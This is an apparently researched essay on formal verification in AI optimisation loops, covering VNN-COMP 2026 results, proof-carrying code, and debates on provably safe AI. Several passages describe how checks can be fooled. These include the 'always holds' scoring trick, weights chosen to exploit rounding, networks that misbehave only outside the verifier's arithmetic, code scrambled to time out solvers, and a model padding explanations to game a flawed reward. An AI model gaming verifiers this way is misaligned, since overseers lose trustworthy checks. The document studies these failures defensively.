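When every input is 0 or 1, the clause expression is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The expression in x is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these expressions 0 therefore solves the puzzle, and a proof that no such input exists shows that the puzzle has no solution.

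Straight-line bounds help little here. If every variable is 0.5, every three-part clause expression is 0. The expression in x is 0.5, which should rule this input out. But the best line above relu(2x − 1) is x, so with these bounds the tool can show only that the expression is at least x − x = 0. It therefore has to split on one variable after another. Four tools still solved all 100 of the benchmark's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables, so even problems built to be hard are often manageable.

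The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network is written. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that the verifier needs to split. An optimisation loop that rejects whatever its verifier can't settle in time may therefore reject one version of a network and accept another that behaves identically.

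### What the tools could settle in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

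| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
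| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. A tool solves a problem by either proving the claim or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved the claim for 1,982 problems, or 59% of the total, and found counterexamples for 1,182. The difference between solving a problem and proving the claim is clearest for the sentence classifiers, where the tool solved every problem, but in 61% of them the network misclassified something in the region around a sentence and its paraphrases.

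The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. All 18 claims about the largest network were proved, but some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved. The team that proposed these problems had removed any that a simple method could prove or an attack could refute, so the share solved reflects this selection as much as the networks.

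The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Because an AI system wrote Vibecheck for a task with public benchmarks, its clean record doesn't prove that it is sound.

#### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, while α,β-CROWN had one. These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so its total is weak evidence of how often it would approve a bad network.

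False proofs are also harder to detect. If a tool reports that a claim holds, the organisers mark it wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 claims held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. Its answers may all be right, but a program that always printed "holds" would have got the same score. The team that proposed the benchmark warns that it may not reveal unsound tools, because the team filtered out most of the claims with known counterexamples.

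A program could exploit this weakness by always answering "holds". An incorrect answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, but the score for each benchmark can't fall below zero. No tool found a counterexample on four of the main track's benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points in the final ranking. Based on the published results, the program would therefore have earned at least 400 points. The winner had 2,344, but three entrants had fewer than 500.

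SAT ReLU removes the benefit of this trick because its creator knows the right answers in advance. SoundnessBench does so by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN gave its one wrong answer on SoundnessBench. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require every "holds" answer to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

### Certificates that fail on the deployed network

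Most of these tools assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can make a proof wrong about the network as it actually runs. GPU kernels have the same problem, but whoever trains a network controls its weights and can choose them to make the rounding errors large.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on a simple certification method. The method calculates a limit, L, on how quickly the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input changes. If the leading class is ahead of another class by more than L × ε, no input within distance ε can put the other class in front. For example, if L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the gap can change by at most 1.5, so a lead of 2 is safe. The certifier Murray tested had a formal proof of correctness and used exact fractions, so its own calculations had no rounding errors.

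On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray's search found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none at the distances people normally use. Murray then changed the weights of the handwritten-digit model to add 1,000,000 to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost perfectly cancel in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic can only represent numbers near a million in steps of 0.0625, so rounding errors remain after the subtraction.

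The altered model still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those approved. The same change to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, led to 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. Both counts of false certificates are minimums because the search could have missed some. The experiment shows that a loop could get false certificates without changing the certifier, but not that ordinary training would find such weights, because Murray chose them deliberately.

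Murray's remedy is to work out how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the region, and to require a larger lead:

> lead > L × ε + rounding allowance

The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It also had to reject some good ones, but this made little difference except on CIFAR-10. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier that runs is a separate, unproved Python program, so it belongs to the trusted base.

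#### Networks that detect how they are run

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks whose behaviour depends on the software and hardware that run them. One of their units calculates:

> 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. When units like this are connected to a classifier of handwritten digits, the result can decide whether the network gives its normal answers or wrong ones. One such network classified 98.11% of the images correctly in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 64-bit.

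Other versions responded to the order of additions, which can depend on how many images the network processes at once. On a graphics processor, one version got 0.11% of images right when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on these networks. All ten missed the change of precision and the hardest version of the change of order, although that version did not misbehave in any of the eight environments where the researchers ran it. The verifiers were sound about the network as a mathematical function, but an optimiser that knows which arithmetic the verifier uses could produce a network that behaves well in that arithmetic and badly in use.

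If the deployed network always adds numbers in the same known order, a tool can calculate its bounds using the same order and rounding. This is much harder on a graphics processor, where the order may vary from run to run. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), an earlier demonstration of false guarantees, suggests using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

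Rounding also makes it harder to judge the tools. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 competition required the input to lie strictly inside the region. If the output violated the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points but didn't count against tools that had proved the claim.

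### Robust but useless classifiers

An optimiser can game a robustness certificate without exploiting rounding errors. By the usual definition, which Murray also uses, a network is robust at x if it gives every nearby input the same class as x. A network that labels every image "cat" meets this definition for all images and all distances, so it scores 100% if the score is the share of images with a certificate.

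The definition of robustness is a weak specification because it doesn't require the network's answer to be correct. Researchers usually fix this by counting an image only if the network classifies it correctly and a tool can prove that the network is robust around that image. A network that gives every image the same label then scores 10% on ten equally common classes. This measure is called certified accuracy or verified robust accuracy, and some researchers train networks specifically to raise it.

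The competition included six such networks, which Konstantin Kaulen had trained. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for the four CIFAR-10 networks, where ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Network | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
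| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Training networks to withstand larger changes makes them much less accurate. The networks trained for 8/255 misclassify over 40% of unaltered images, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

Certified accuracy also counts timeouts as failures. At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide one's. But if every image that timed out were robust, the standard network's true score would be 72.62% and the wide one's 74.61%, so the wide network might be the more robust of the two. A loop that maximises certified accuracy favours networks that are easy to verify as well as networks that are robust.

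Certified accuracy also covers only small changes to the test images. It doesn't show how the network handles a new photograph or a familiar object in fog. A certifier can check new images as they arrive, but their correct labels are unknown, so the certificate shows only that small changes wouldn't alter the network's answer.

### Proving the wrapper instead of the network

Another approach leaves the network unverified and puts it inside a program that checks its output. The proof then covers the program and doesn't depend on the weights. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, use this approach for agents that call language models or smaller networks. In simplified form, each call to a model looks like this:

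```
repeat up to K times:
    y = model(x)
    if contract(x, y):
        return y
return fallback(x, y)
```

The contract is a condition that the program can test on every output. The fallback is ordinary code, and Dafny must prove that it always meets the contract. Every value that leaves the wrapper therefore meets the contract, even if the model produces nonsense. Later training can't break this guarantee, because the proof holds for any weights.

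One of Banerjee and colleagues' examples is to recover an unknown formula from noisy data. The user knows that, for x of at least 0, the formula's value is never below x^0.8 when x is at most 1, and never below √x when x is at least 1. A language model proposed the form

> f(x) = a · x^d

in which two small neural networks choose a and d. Their contracts keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. If a network goes outside its range, the fallback moves the number to the nearest end of the range.

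These ranges are enough for the proof. When x is between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.8. When x is 1 or more, a larger exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least √x. Multiplying by a can't make either result smaller, because a is at least 1. Training then only has to fit the data. It produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x). Dafny rejected another proposal, a straight line whose slope and height could both be 0, before any training.

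A contract can hold even if the model contributes nothing useful. In another example, a language model adds invariants and other annotations to a Dafny program. The contract requires the result to be a valid program with the original code unchanged. If all the model's attempts fail, the fallback returns the original program, which meets the contract but lacks the annotations. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also reward the agent for doing the task and train the model to meet the contract without the fallback.

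In experiments, the system never broke a specification and outperformed the other methods tested. With invariants it generated, Dafny could verify 97.0% of the programs in one benchmark, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. On an airline customer service benchmark, where the specification covered policies such as who can get a refund, the system completed 52.6% of the tasks and failed the rest without violating any of those policies.

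The trusted base here includes mathematical facts about the functions an agent may call and the checkers that users supply, such as the one that checks whether a refund follows the policy.

### Safety certificates for learned controllers

A network that steers a drone or a car acts again and again, so checking one output at a time isn't enough. A safety certificate covers the whole sequence of actions. It is a function h that gives each state s of the system a number, and the proof has to show two things:

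> if h(s) ≥ 0, then s is safe
>
> if h(s) ≥ 0, then h(next(s)) ≥ 0

Here next(s) is the state after the controller acts once. If the system starts in a state where h is at least 0, it stays in such states and is therefore always safe. The reasoning is the same as for a loop invariant.

Suppose a trolley at position s has to stay between −1 and 1. At each step, a network moves it by some distance u, and a tool has proved that u is always within 0.1 of −0.5s. The next position, s + u, is then within 0.1 of 0.5s. If the trolley starts between −1 and 1, its next position lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The certificate h(s) = 1 − |s| meets both conditions. Even if friction or a slope moved the trolley by up to another 0.4 at each step, it would stay between −1 and 1.

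In practice, h is often also a neural network. Cersyve, one of the competition's benchmarks, contains such certificates for systems with two to six state variables. It combines the certificate, the controller and the model of the system into one network so that an ordinary tool can check it over the whole range of states.

To prove that a system settles at its target, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is a function that falls at every step until the system arrives. The competition's benchmark for this used a small ReLU network to model the physics of a drone that moves in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool proved any of them.

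An optimiser could game these certificates too, for example by setting h to −1 everywhere. The certificate would then be valid but vacuous, because no state meets the premise of either condition. A specification should therefore also require h to be at least 0 in every state where the system may start. A drone could also stay safe by never taking off, so the score has to include whether it completes its flights.

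### Could proofs cover general AI systems?

Some researchers want to extend this approach to the most capable AI systems. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proofs offered the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. An important part of their case is that a powerful AI system could write the proof even if nobody trusts the system, because a small, trusted program can check the proof.

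*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a framework that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier's guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a proof that the chance of serious harm is below some limit.

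Tegmark has also suggested verifying code extracted from a network instead of the network itself. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that analysed a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the extracted code, so people who keep running the network still need to prove that it matches the code. Addition also has an exact specification, which most tasks of a general AI system don't.

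In the same talk, Tegmark proposed banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without them. The comparison supports numerical limits on risk but not necessarily proofs, because drug regulators get their numbers from clinical trials.

#### The case against

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the physical world can't be described in the way formal verification requires. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very difficult to collect. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades.

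Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Some proposals would need a formal account of what harms the human body, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of human RNA does, and predicting its effects would also require quantum chemistry. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

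Supporters accept many of the specific limits, but they expect AI to create much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, which makes strong guarantees more necessary. They also expect AI systems to become much better at mathematics, which makes proofs easier to find. This is a good answer to the complaint that proofs take too much work, and finding proofs has already become much easier for code. But if a model leaves out the relevant biology, better mathematics can't show what an unstudied molecule does to a cell, and somebody still has to do the experiments.

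The possibility that the world model is wrong also limits what a probabilistic proof can promise. Suppose the proof shows that the chance of harm is at most p if the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some important way is q. Then:

> chance of harm ≤ p + q

If p is one in a million and q is 1%, the total is still about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly change it. An optimiser can make matters worse, because a plan may look good precisely where the model is wrong. Builders can allow for known errors, as in the trolley example, only if they know roughly how large those errors might be.

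#### Where the world and the harm can be specified

The dispute is easier to settle for particular systems than for AI in general. A useful proof needs an adequate description of how the system's surroundings respond and a precise definition of harm. The table shows whether five systems meet these requirements. The answers are judgements, not results from a study.

| System | Can people specify how its surroundings respond? | Can they specify the harm? |
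|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel | Yes, if the model includes rounding and memory | Yes, output that differs too much from the reference |
| Drone in an empty hall | Approximately, with measured limits on the error | Yes, a collision or leaving the permitted area |
| Airline service agent | Yes for the booking system, no for the customers | Partly, as violations of written policy |
| Machine that makes DNA | Yes for the machine, no for living things | Only for sequences already known to be dangerous |
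| General assistant with internet access | No | No |

Most of the 2026 results concern systems like those in the first three rows. Many language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition, and the claims about that network covered only changes to pixels. The results make a good case for proofs in narrow settings but are weak evidence that the same methods will scale to a general assistant.

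Supporters of formal verification could respond by narrowing what a general system may do. For example, if an AI system can act only through a DNA-making machine, a wrapper program could check each order, and engineers could prove that the wrapper blocks every sequence on a list of known dangers. That proof would be useful, but the list is a weak specification of "harmless". An optimiser looking for sequences with some useful effect could still propose a dangerous one that isn't on the list, and the wrapper would let it through.

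## Running a verifier inside the search

An optimisation loop can run its verifier on every candidate, only on the candidates it is about to build on, or only on the final winner. Running it less often saves time but changes which candidates survive, and sometimes no sound candidate is left at the end.

### Where the verifier runs

Suppose a loop runs for 50 rounds, generates 100 candidates in each and keeps ten as starting points for the next. A share c of its top scorers cheat, and the verifier rejects all of these and accepts the rest. If each top scorer cheats independently of the others, finding one sound candidate takes on average this many checks:

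> 1 / (1 − c)

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* classed 73.8% of its KernelBench optimisations as reward hacking. That figure included many legitimate optimisations, so it is a pessimistic value for c. With c = 0.738, finding one sound candidate takes about 3.8 checks and finding ten takes about 38. The table uses two minutes per check, about as long as Volta's slower comparisons.

| What the verifier checks | Checks in the whole search | Time on one processor core |
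|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 5,000 | 167 hours |
| Top scorers, until ten pass in each round | about 1,900 | 64 hours |
| Top scorers of the last round, until one passes | about 4 | 8 minutes |

Checking every candidate takes the most compute but gives the loop the most information. The score can include the verdict and anything else the verifier proves, such as a limit on the candidate's error. The main danger is that nearly every candidate fails and gets the same low score, so the loop has no basis for choosing which to build on. The loop also has 5,000 chances to hit a bug in the verifier, and it will build on any candidate that hits one.

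Checking only the candidates selected for the next round avoids verifying low scorers that the loop would drop anyway. Exploits still can't enter the archive, so c should fall in later rounds, and the actual number of checks may be well below 1,900. But a faster algorithm may need several changes before anyone can prove it correct, and the loop will never reach it if a strict filter discards every intermediate version.

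If top scorers cheat independently, checking only the winner takes by far the least computation. That assumption is optimistic, because once an exploit wins a round, many later candidates are modified copies of it with the same flaw. In the extreme case, all the top scorers use the same exploit in 73.8% of searches, and none do in the rest. The overall share of cheats is the same, but when the winner fails, checking the next candidates on the list no longer helps. The operators then need an average of 3.8 whole searches, instead of 3.8 checks, to get one sound winner.

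A final check is more dependable when the search can make only safe changes. CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper and colleagues published in 2023, searches for fast cryptographic machine code by making changes that should preserve the program's behaviour, such as reordering independent instructions. It then proves that the fastest version it found is equivalent to the original. Its developers designed the checker and the search together, so valid programs should always pass. If a language model rewrites the code freely instead, the checker may reject even valid programs.

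### A search that lost every provable design

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) tests where to place a verifier. Its search loop designs controllers for a spacecraft that has to dock with a target. Each candidate pairs a controller with a certificate, a function whose value must shrink at every step. From this pair, the verifier calculates an upper limit on the docking time and checks that the spacecraft obeys a speed limit. The verifier uses exact fractions and takes milliseconds.

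They ran the same random search 20 times with and without the verifier. When the search ranked designs only by simulated cost, none of the 10,120 new designs had a valid certificate. Of the 560 designs in the starting populations, 144 were certified, but none of these remained after the first round. When the search still ranked by simulated cost but reserved half of its places for certified designs, 515 of the 10,120 new designs were certified.

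Jain and colleagues looked for new certificates for the 9,399 controllers that passed a quick numerical screen, in case the unverified search had found good controllers but not valid certificates for them. Their most thorough method took 3.7 hours of computing and found two certificates.

The other controllers may still be safe, since a different kind of certificate might prove it. The candidates were short lists of numbers, so a search over program code could behave differently. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a search can move towards candidates its operators can't prove safe, even when those candidates do well in simulation.

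Using the proof as the score gave better designs than using it only to reserve places. When the loop ranked designs by their proved docking time, the median was 152 steps, compared with 344 when it ranked them by simulated cost.

A search loop can also run different checks at different stages. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of its AlphaEvolve guidance, recommends keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes. If the full evaluation takes longer, it suggests running a quick check on every candidate and the full evaluation only on promising ones. Jain and colleagues did something similar on a harder problem, controlling a spacecraft's orientation. Their loop used fast floating-point checks, and exact checks afterwards confirmed all 158 final designs they counted.

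A substitute for the verifier that takes less computation can also be badly wrong. In another of their docking experiments, the loop optimised a rough estimate of the proved docking time. Two final designs had the same estimate, but their proved times were 59 and 2,896 steps.

### When the verifier returns "unknown"

A verifier may prove that a candidate is correct, find a counterexample, or run out of time. In the last case it returns "unknown", and the search loop needs a rule for handling that result.

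Counting a verifier's "unknown" result as failure preserves the guarantee but rejects some correct candidates. It also favours code that is easy to prove correct. Simple algorithms often have simple proofs, so a search for speed can end up favouring them over faster, more complex ones.

The results in Breen and colleagues' *AxDafny* (2026) fit this pattern. The system writes programs and proofs in Dafny. On 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest tasks, it produced 52 verified programs, which the researchers compiled to Python and ran on the original tests. Six passed, 44 exceeded the time limit and two ran out of memory. Slow algorithms may have been easier to prove correct, but compiling Dafny to Python also slows programs, and the results don't separate the two causes.

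Counting "unknown" as success is much riskier. A program might store the answers to the visible tests and return 0 for every other input. A solver would normally find a counterexample quickly. But if the program first scrambles its input with many multiplications and remainders, the solver may time out, even though almost any new input would expose the fault. The program passes the tests and runs fast, so the loop keeps it. Over many rounds, selection favours code that the verifier can't analyse.

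#### Evaluators that score too generously

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an evaluator gives too much credit. The experiment is relevant because accepting unproved candidates also makes an evaluator too generous. However, its "verifiers" are reward functions, and it doesn't involve a prover or an "unknown" verdict.

The task was to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each policy depended on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program could determine exactly which features mattered for each decision, so the researchers could give every explanation an exact score for quality. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model for 150 steps, using either this score or a flawed version of it.

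Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731 on policies it had not seen. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. One flawed reward checked only that the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model trained on it learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight features when three would have been enough. Its score on the flawed reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667.

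Evaluators that scored too low could also reduce the true score, which fell to 0.678 when random errors affected 15% of the features. But for a given rate of ranking errors, generous evaluators did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the strict side.

How much the padding reward lowers the true score is less certain. In ten repeat runs with other software and models, the score was always lower than with exact training, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of about 0.22.

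#### Keeping unproved candidates without accepting them

A loop can also treat "unknown" as a separate result. It can give a high-scoring candidate more solver time, run extra tests to look for a counterexample, or build on the unproved candidate without returning it as the final design. Jain and colleagues took the last approach by reserving half the places for certified designs. Uncertified designs could fill the other half, but the loop could return only a certified one. This lets the search develop unfinished ideas, though an exploit can still spread through the unreserved places.

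### Why pass-or-fail rewards can teach nothing

Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model writes eight programs, each program earns a reward of 1 if it passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and only one passes. The average reward is 0.125. The passing program is 0.875 above the average and each failing program is 0.125 below it, so training makes programs like the passing one more likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch.

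If the model makes K attempts and each passes independently with probability p, the chance of getting both passes and failures is:

> 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that a batch of eight is informative |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 8% |

At p = 0.01, the model would need 69 attempts per task to make an informative batch more likely than not. Tan's Dafny training run used eight, which explains why Tan also gave a small reward for programs that only compiled.

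The average of p over many tasks can be misleading. If a model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 0.3, but no batch is informative. Trainers therefore need tasks that the model solves some of the time.

The same problem appears when success is too easy. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a reward that checked only whether the model named the right decision, which it nearly always did. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all the attempts earned the same reward, so the model had no difference to learn from.

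Evolutionary search can stall for similar reasons. Jain and colleagues tried CMA-ES, a standard method that adapts its random changes during the search. Its first changes to the docking designs were so large that nearly every new design failed, and the typical run stopped after 56 of its 534 permitted proposals. With initial changes a hundredth of the size and a better rule for restarting, it used all 534 proposals and cut the median docking time from 182 steps to 121.

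A search can also pass the verifier repeatedly without making progress. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for a better proved bound on the Korenblum constant, a number from complex analysis. Of 103 programs, 88 passed without improving the starting bound and 15 failed. The language model made only cosmetic edits that left the proof's structure unchanged. This was a single run with one model, but it shows how strict verification can make small, safe edits the easiest way for a program to survive selection.

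### Partial credit

A loop can get more information from failures by giving partial credit. Ma and colleagues did this for proof obligations, and their largest model solved far more tasks than with a pass-or-fail reward. But partial credit also gives the search something new to exploit.

The specification for finding the largest element of a list requires the result to be at least as large as every element and to be one of the elements. A program that returns the first element meets the second requirement, and one that returns the sum of the absolute values meets the first. Each could earn half credit, and a search loop may fill its archive with both, even though neither is halfway to a correct program.

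Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve gives conflicting advice on how to score incorrect programs. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends making correctness "a hard gate, not part of the reward function", so that a wrong candidate gets a failing score however fast it is. It calls this the main defence against gaming. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, and a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests. It recommends this so that the search can rank failures by how close they are to working.

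A third page, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, warns that the search may ignore a soft penalty if breaking the constraint pays better. Its remedy is a much larger penalty. Suppose the score is:

> speedup − w × share of tests failed

Suppose a program's score is its reported speedup minus w times the fraction of tests it fails. An honest program that passes every test with a twofold speedup scores 2. An exploit that fails one test in five but reports a 50-fold speedup scores 50 − 0.2w, so w must be more than 240 for the honest program to win. If the exploit reports a 120-fold speedup, w must be more than 590. Nobody can choose a safe value of w in advance unless the reported speedup has an upper limit.

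A loop can use partial credit without this problem by ranking correctness ahead of speed:

> if any test fails: score = share of tests passed − 1
>
> if all tests pass: score = speedup

Every failing program now scores below zero, and every passing program scores above zero. Failing programs still get different scores, so the loop can build on the better ones, but a false speedup can't rank a failing program above a passing one.

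Google's pages discuss tests, but a program that games all of them would still get the full speedup as its score. A search loop with a verifier can require a proof before it counts the speedup, and use the tests only to rank programs that have no proof. Programs that game the tests may still take up places in the archive, but they can't win the search.

### Candidates that carry their own proofs

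In 1997 George Necula introduced proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a given policy. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, and doesn't have to trust the supplier or search for a proof.

In an optimisation loop, the candidate's author has to find the proof. The proof-checking core only checks the steps, which is usually much faster than finding them. The loop can reject any candidate without a valid proof, so it no longer needs a special rule for "unknown". The author still faces that uncertainty. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failed proof doesn't show whether the code is wrong or the proof is incomplete. But an author who understands the code can add a missing lemma or rewrite the program to make it easier to prove.

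Ye and colleagues asked a coding agent using GPT-5.6 Sol to speed up 189 small Lean functions and prove each new version equal to the original. One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the most entries you can pick from a list, in order, so that each is larger than the one before. The original tries both taking and skipping each entry, which can produce 2ⁿ branches for a list of n entries. The agent's version stores intermediate results in a table and takes about n² steps. It ran more than 4,000 times faster in the tests.

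The proof was the hard part, because the two versions organise the work differently. The agent proved a lemma that matches each table lookup to a call in the original, for every remaining part of the list and every possible previous entry.

The agent found a faster, proved version of 156 of the 189 functions (82.5%). Most gains were small, with a median speedup of 1.12 times across all 189, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast. For the other 33, the agent may have failed to find a faster version or failed to prove one.

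A proof of equality also makes it safer to show the agent which inputs the harness will time. The agent can tune its program to those inputs, but it can't give wrong answers on others. Ye and colleagues suggest a way to do this openly. If a fast program g is correct only when a condition P holds, such as the list being sorted, the agent can submit:

```
if P(x):
    return g(x)
else:
    return f(x)
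```

Here f is the original program. The agent has to prove that g equals f whenever P holds, and the combined program is then correct for every input.

The approach is harder to apply to existing software, because little of it is written in Lean. Ye and colleagues had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and checked the translations with tests. In 17 of the translated applications, the optimising agents produced 92 proved rewrites, which made the applications about 1.12 times faster on average. The optimised Lean versions still ran at about 15% of the speed of the original applications. The proofs cover only the optimisation, so they don't rule out mistakes in the translation.

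### How often models produce verified programs

Reported success rates in 2026 range from under 7% to 95%, partly because the benchmarks leave different amounts of work to the model. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave models a finished Lean specification and asked for a program and a proof. *Vero* (2026) sets the same task for whole repositories, in which many functions have to work together. The full task in Xie and colleagues' *VeriContest* (2026) starts with an English description, and the model has to write the specification as well.

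| Benchmark | What the model has to write | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Yao's 423 Lean tasks | Program and proof | 95.0%, with up to 50 model calls per task |
| 43 Lean repositories in *Vero* | Programs and proofs | 27 repositories, or 63% |
| Programming-contest problems in *VeriContest* | Specification, program and proof | 6.76% |

In *VeriContest*, the best model was much better at writing programs than at specifying them or proving them correct. It wrote a correct program for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%, and when given both, it completed the proof for 13.82%. These figures are from May 2026 and are probably outdated. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) also identifies proofs as the bottleneck and introduces a new verifier for the benchmark.

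Planning the program and the proof together seems to help. *P³* (2026) did this on three benchmarks, two of textbook algorithms and one from real code libraries. With Claude Opus 4.7, it solved 74.6%, 48.1% and 22.2% of the tasks, 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points more than the better of two simpler methods.

High scores need the same scrutiny as high speedups. Yao's tasks come from Bursuc and colleagues' collection, which includes some weak specifications. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 proof tasks under the benchmark's rules, with up to eight attempts per task. The number fell to 89 after the researchers excluded proofs that used disallowed axioms.

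Agents can also produce more proof than anyone could review line by line. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, with many Claude Code agents working in parallel. The agents have written 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, and they are allowed to change the intermediate specifications. The risk is limited because the final theorem doesn't mention those specifications. People can concentrate on reviewing that theorem and the axioms it depends on, which the project's automatic checks report.

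### Can a fixed reward stay effective?

Evolutionary search needs a fitness function to decide which candidates survive. Natural selection may take an animal's whole lifetime to test its fitness. Supporters of formal verification argue that a proof is a better fitness function because a computer can often check it in seconds and it covers every permitted input. Other people can recheck the proof without trusting whoever ran the search. If supporters are right, proofs could make a search faster and safer.

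The speed advantage applies to checking a proof, not to finding one. *VeriContest* shows that models can be far better at writing programs than at proving them correct. A search for fast code also has to measure running time.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, raises the broader objection that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, because every reward only approximates what people want. Stronger models find more of the differences between the two, so developers have to keep changing the evaluator. The team wants a reward that is cheap enough for training, faithful to people's intentions and resistant to gaming, but says that existing methods usually achieve only two of the three.

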